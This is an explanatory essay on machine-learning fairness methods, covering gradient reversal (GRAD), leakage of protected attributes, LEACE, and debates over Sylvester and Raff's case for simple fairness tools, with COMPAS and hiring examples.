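Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced gradient reversal in 2015 for domain adaptation, in which a model has labels for one source of data but must also work on another. The second branch of their network predicts which source an example came from, and reversing its gradient pushes the trunk towards features that look alike in both. In GRAD, the second branch instead predicts the protected attribute, such as whether a person is a woman or a man.

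*Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* goes too far when it says in its abstract that no methods existed for making arbitrary neural networks fair. Edwards and Storkey had trained networks against an adversary for fairness in 2015, and Alex Beutel and colleagues did so in 2017. Elazar and Goldberg cite the 2017 work, and Ganin and Lempitsky's, for the training set-up they implement with gradient reversal. GRAD's more defensible contribution is simplicity, since it needs only an extra branch and a change of sign in an existing network.

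Adel and colleagues built almost the same thing a year later but used validation data to choose the weight, which was 0.8 for Adult and 0.3 for COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants in the United States reoffend. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.8 would give a combined gradient of 0.484, with the label still clearly dominant. They report an accuracy of 88.6% on Adult, where the majority class makes up 75.9% of the data, and a gap of 0.14 between men and women, so their network was clearly distinguishing between people.

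Their figures need some caution, though. Without the fairness term, they report an accuracy of 90.1% on Adult and a gap of 0.71, which can't both be right if the predictions are plain yes-or-no answers. A gap that large would require predicting high incomes for at least 71% of one group. Only about 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so accuracy could not be above about 80%. Delobelle and colleagues could reproduce the COMPAS results only by changing the task to identifying high-risk defendants.

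### Recovering the attribute after training

Even when the attribute branch predicts no better than chance, the features may still contain information about the attribute. The branch is only one predictor, and the features keep changing while it learns. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by freezing the trunk after training, then training a new classifier on its features with the same design as the attribute branch.

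In their main example, they balanced the data so that chance accuracy was 50%. The branch predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, while the fresh classifier reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on new ones. They also tried to hide race, gender and age in a second task, which was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user.

| Main task | Hidden attribute | Recovery after ordinary training | Recovery after gradient reversal |
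|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tweet | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Gradient reversal removed some information in every case, but little for gender and age. Larger attribute branches and different weights helped only in some cases. Training against five attribute branches at once lowered the recovery of race in the first task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that anyone using the method should check the features with a separately trained classifier.

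Delobelle and colleagues found a worse failure on COMPAS, in which gradient reversal made race easier to recover. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well race could be predicted. The attribute branch scored 0.44, but a fresh classifier scored 0.92, compared with 0.71 for an ordinary network.

Delobelle and colleagues explain that reversing the gradient pushes the trunk to increase the branch's errors, which it can do without removing the information. For example, it can encode race strongly in a form that the branch currently misclassifies. This is a version of the problem with rewarding wrong guesses, which GRAD was designed to avoid. The evidence comes from one dataset, and they use it to motivate their own method, which adds deliberately misleading training examples. But it shows that the attribute branch can score low while the trunk still encodes race.

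How much a leak of the protected attribute matters depends on whether people use the network's predictions or its features. Someone who receives only GRAD-Pred's predictions may never see the information left in the features. GRAD-Auto outputs the features themselves, so a later model could recover the attribute from them.

### Removing the attribute by formula

Raff later worked with Nora Belrose and others on a method that replaces the contest with a calculation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at predicting an attribute if and only if every group has the same average features. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible:

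$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average feature vector, and $W$ rescales the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ converts that part back to the original scale before the formula subtracts it. For an attribute with two values, this removes at most one direction from the features. The method has no weight to choose and no training that might become unstable.

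The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If every woman has a feature value of 0, and half the men have $-1$ and half have $1$, both averages are 0 and LEACE changes nothing. A classifier that checks whether the value is 0 would still identify everyone's gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main removal method, also points out that even a linear score can sometimes still rank members of one group above the other, because equal averages don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5.

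### Gradient reversal in recent studies

Researchers still use gradient reversal for fairness, usually with a tuned weight. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested it on 24,000 synthetic job applications in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026). They trained networks on hiring scores biased by gender, then counted how many of the 100 candidates with the best unbiased scores each network ranked in its own top 100. They repeated this with nine language models that converted the applicants' biographies into numbers.

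With the original biographies, gradient reversal narrowed the gap for all nine models between the share of top men found and the share of top women found. With RoBERTa, for example, the gap fell from 0.545 to 0.212. The average share found also rose for every model, so the networks weren't collapsing to a constant answer.

Deleting names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, without gradient reversal, produced a smaller gap than gradient reversal on the original text for eight of the nine models. Adding gradient reversal to the edited biographies narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys recommend gradient reversal as a supplement to editing the text.

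Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, looked at whether a hate-speech detection model's explanations match human ones equally well for posts about different groups. Raising the regularization weight from 0.1 to 1.0 halved the largest gap between groups, from 0.048 to 0.024. Accuracy at 1.0 was 0.7578, slightly below its peak of 0.7627 at a weight of 0.5. However, explanation quality is a different goal from equal predictions.

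Other results for adversarial training on the Adult dataset are less encouraging. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a gap between men and women of 16.3 percentage points for an earlier adversarial method, with a standard deviation of 7.5. The paper's own method, which adds a fairness penalty to the loss instead of training an adversary, had a gap of 2.1 points and was slightly more accurate.

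Leakage also remains a problem. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), Paul, Ferrari and colleagues predicted the ages of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as sex and tissue type. To keep the attribute branch strong, they updated it five times for every two updates that made the trunk hide the attributes. A simple logistic regression could still recover a considerable amount of the hidden information. Recovery mostly fell as the weight increased, but Paul and colleagues warn that too large a weight can remove signals the model needs for its main task.

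## The argument for simple fairness tools

Raff and Sylvester deliberately kept both methods simple, for reasons they gave in *What About Applied Fairness?* and more fully in "Trimming the Thorns", their article for the IEEE Computer Society. Their premise is that most machine learning systems in use have no fairness measure at all. They want as many people as possible to add one, so they try to reduce the mental effort and computation required. If adding fairness takes too much time or money, they expect companies to drop it. They don't approve of this, but they treat it as a fact that researchers have to plan around.

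Raff and Sylvester cite no survey to support the premise and say the article reflects their own experience building systems in universities and industry. They also limit the argument to technical fixes in fields where people are going to use AI anyway. They leave aside whether courts, for example, should use it at all.

### Disagreements over definitions

Sylvester and Raff first argue that when a team with no fairness measure adopts a reasonable one, researchers should applaud it, even if those researchers would have chosen differently. Philosophers have never settled on one definition of fairness, and public opinion changes. Race-based mortgage rules that now look plainly unfair were once widely accepted in the United States. Once a team has a measure, it has a stake in fairness and can improve on its choice later. Other teams in the company may copy it. Accusing the team of choosing wrongly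 can make it defend its choice more firmly.

Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with other measures on which the tool was fair.

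Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people with different rates of reoffending:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

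In both groups, a person the tool flags has a 60% chance of reoffending. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The Discrimination score, which compares only the share of each group that the tool flags, is 0.30. An imperfect tool generally can't equalise all three measures across groups that reoffend at different rates.

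Sylvester and Raff see the COMPAS dispute as a clash between two definitions of fairness. They believe Northpointe made an earnest effort on fairness before the story broke, and they worry that the bad publicity will scare other companies away from the subject. Their evidence for that earlier effort is thin, since the only Northpointe document they cite is its reply to ProPublica.

Green and Hu (2018) read the same dispute differently in *The Myth in the Methodology*, a paper from the workshop where Sylvester and Raff presented their first version. They point out that COMPAS made many mistakes about both groups, which a comparison between groups can't reveal. Sentencing also has several aims, including deterrence and rehabilitation, but COMPAS predicts only reoffending. Judges who see its scores may start to give more weight to keeping people locked up. Green and Hu also warn that definitions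 of fairness aren't all equally legitimate just because no tool can satisfy them all. They think there can still be a right answer, even though the mathematics rules out an easy one. This is a serious objection to Sylvester and Raff's reading, because one of two conflicting definitions may suit a decision about someone's freedom much better than the other.

Some evidence suggests that bad publicity does make companies nervous. When Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) sought interviews for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, many people feared leaks to the press, and these and other worries often led people to decline. But the teams they did interview often learned of serious problems only through customer complaints or news stories. Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) lists a few cases in which companies or governments responded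 to a biased algorithm, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener, and says none of it would have happened without outside pressure. So criticism may deter some teams from starting work on fairness, but it also pushes others to fix their systems.

### Self-driving cars and the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Some commentators have argued that self-driving cars need a solution to such dilemmas before they go on the road. Sylvester and Raff reply that no human driver meets this standard. People in an accident react by instinct, and driving tests don't cover ethics. Even a car programmed with the right answer might be unable to act on it, for example because its brakes had failed. It would also have to estimate things like each person's risk of dying, and those estimates would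 often be wrong.

Raff and Sylvester would rather make trolley dilemmas rarer than wait for philosophers to solve them. If self-driving cars reduced deaths by 90%, they reason, trolley situations would also fall by 90%. Human drivers kill about a million people a year, so waiting for a philosophical solution could mean many deaths. They still want thorough safety testing before any public release.

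The 90% figure is an assumption, and it doesn't apply to dilemmas as directly as Sylvester and Raff suggest, since most of the deaths avoided could come from ordinary crashes in which nobody faced a choice between victims. The comparison with fairness is also weaker than it looks, because almost everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better and we can count them, while fairness has no agreed unit. They admit this, and say it is only for brevity that they write about fairness as something that can be objectively improved. Without a common unit, it can be hard to tell whether an imperfect fairness measure has made things better.

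### The cost of extra settings

The third part of the argument is that fairness methods often add several hyper-parameters, each of which multiplies the number of models a developer may have to train. Trying five values for each of two settings, for example, takes 25 training runs. Sylvester and Raff calculate that a hypothetical 25-fold increase would bring the cost of training GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to more than $100 million. They see it as an ethical problem in itself that only the richest organisations could then afford the fair version.

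Raff and Sylvester recommend methods that add at most one hyper-parameter, and accept that these may not find the best balance between fairness and accuracy. Of their own two methods, Fair Forests adds none and GRAD adds one.

But the GPT-3 example has little bearing on the models they tested. A forest for a dataset the size of Adult trains in seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer, so even thirty runs take little time. And a user who can't adjust the penalty has no way to weaken it when it destroys the model's ability to predict, as it probably did for both methods on Adult.

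James Foulds and Shimei Pan recommend the opposite approach in "Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?", from the same issue of the bulletin. They first train a model without any fairness method and record its accuracy on validation data. They then search over the fairness settings for the fairest model that keeps at least, say, 95% of that accuracy.

On Adult, the ordinary forest's accuracy was 0.8501, so the minimum would be about 0.808 and the Fair Forest, at 0.7530, would fail. The check wouldn't have helped on German Credit, where the ordinary forest was no better than a constant predictor and the Fair Forest would pass easily.

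Sylvester and Raff describe a similar idea elsewhere in their article. They want tools that automatically choose a fairness measure within a limit on lost accuracy and produce readable reports on the consequences of each option. Such a tool would save the user time and mental effort, but it would probably need many training runs and therefore more computation.

### What they don't claim

Sylvester and Raff end with a long list of claims they are not making. They don't think every definition of fairness suits every situation, and they don't recommend one as a default. They don't think a team deserves praise just for good intentions, or that its first attempt at fairness should be its last. They say technical corrections to biased data are no excuse for ignoring what made the data biased. They also say that they don't want to tell anyone what tone to take, and that criticism is indispensable.

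Raff and Sylvester write that a classifier that assigned labels at random might achieve parity but would be "an ethical disaster", a disclaimer that is especially relevant to their own results. Such a classifier would have a Discrimination near 0 because its labels would not depend on group. A constant predictor is just as uninformative and scores perfectly on both of their fairness measures, so the same objection applies to it.

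The disclaimer limits Sylvester and Raff's defense to imperfect methods that are at least good, but they don't say how a team should check this. To judge whether a method is good enough, the team has to ask what the decision is for and which errors matter most. Those are largely the same questions that make it difficult to choose a definition of fairness, so the team still has to think them through.

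### When equal averages help

Foulds and Pan offer more guidance on that choice. They examine parity measures, which, like Discrimination, compare how often different groups get a favourable outcome. Their main argument for these measures is that the training labels may be unfair. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the medical school at St George's in London developed a program to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's. In copying the panel, the program reduced the chances of women and ethnic minorities, and copying the panel more accurately would not have made it fairer.

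Their counterexample is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, but women had applied more often to the more selective departments, and more than half of the departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Forcing the overall rates to match could have created a new bias. Parity on gender and race separately can also hide unfairness to smaller groups. A model could approve every Black man and white woman and reject all Black women and white men. If the four groups were the same size, it would approve half of each race and half of each gender but no Black women.

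The size of the gap can mislead too. Under a US employment guideline, regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 10% of male applicants and 5% of female applicants, Discrimination is only 0.05, but the women's rate is half the men's, well below the 80% threshold.

Foulds and Pan conclude that parity is useful when people have good reason to suspect an unfair disparity, and that acting on that suspicion may be better than doing nothing. They reason that if the suspicion is wrong, the harm falls on the group better able to bear it. This partly supports Sylvester and Raff, but Foulds and Pan consider parity inappropriate when a disparity has a legitimate explanation, so for them a fairness measure is not always better than none.

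Narayanan's objection is broader because it applies to any measure of the model alone. Companies that sell automated hiring tools advertise that they have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its tool can identify good employees. One video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool that scored people at random could pass an audit for group differences while wasting every applicant's time. Narayanan calls fairness fixes in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the tool covers up a hiring process that doesn't work.

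Outcomes also depend on how people use a model. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Neither Fair Forests nor GRAD could correct a difference like that, because it arises after the model has made its prediction.

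Sylvester and Raff could fairly answer that they set out to discuss only the technical part of the problem. Narayanan also concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. Simple tools may therefore still be useful, but a better fairness score from one of them is weak evidence that people are better off.

### What holds teams back

Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams and surveyed 267 more people in the industry. Their results partly support the premise that fairness gets little attention. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said it got none. Interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time and wanted help finding the effective fix that took the fewest resources. Holstein and colleagues recruited through contacts and sought out teams that had received bad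 publicity, so they may have reached people who cared more than most.

But interviewees usually saw the training data as the best place to intervene, so most teams weren't looking for a simpler training algorithm. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data. Many teams also didn't know the gender or race of individual users, and 70% of those asked said tools that work without this information would be very useful. Fair Forests and GRAD both need the protected attribute for the people in the training data, so teams without it couldn't use either method as it stands.

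Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) report a similar pattern in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, based on interviews with 26 practitioners. Eleven said they had not implemented any fairness techniques. Twelve named data problems as a challenge, while only one named a lack of time. Some complained of unclear definitions and metrics, which supports Sylvester and Raff's concern about mental effort. Time may matter more than that single answer suggests, since deadlines and missing features often took priority over fairness.

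Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether ease of use matters, in *From Expectation to Habit*. They surveyed 181 software practitioners about fairness toolkits, which are free packages of measures and correction methods. They estimated how strongly each of several attitudes predicted the intention to use a toolkit, with the others held constant. Expecting a toolkit to be useful had a standardised effect of 0.465, and habit had an effect of 0.323. Expecting it to be easy to use had an effect of 0.056, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

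This is evidence against putting simplicity first, but Voria and colleagues favoured participants who already knew fairness toolkits well, so people who had given up on them as too difficult were less likely to be in the sample. Ease of use could also matter indirectly, by making a toolkit seem more useful. Still, the result suggests that practitioners want evidence that a method works, which would be hard to provide for a method that reaches perfect fairness by giving everyone the same answer.

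Law may matter more than cost or ease. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of fairness programs at American lenders, reports that many earlier studies identify regulation as a key reason companies work on fairness. It also notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on equal access to credit. Disparate impact, which is close to what Discrimination measures, occurs when a policy harms one group more than another despite applying the same criteria to everyone. Lenders may now have less legal reason to check for it, even if a simple tool makes the check almost free.
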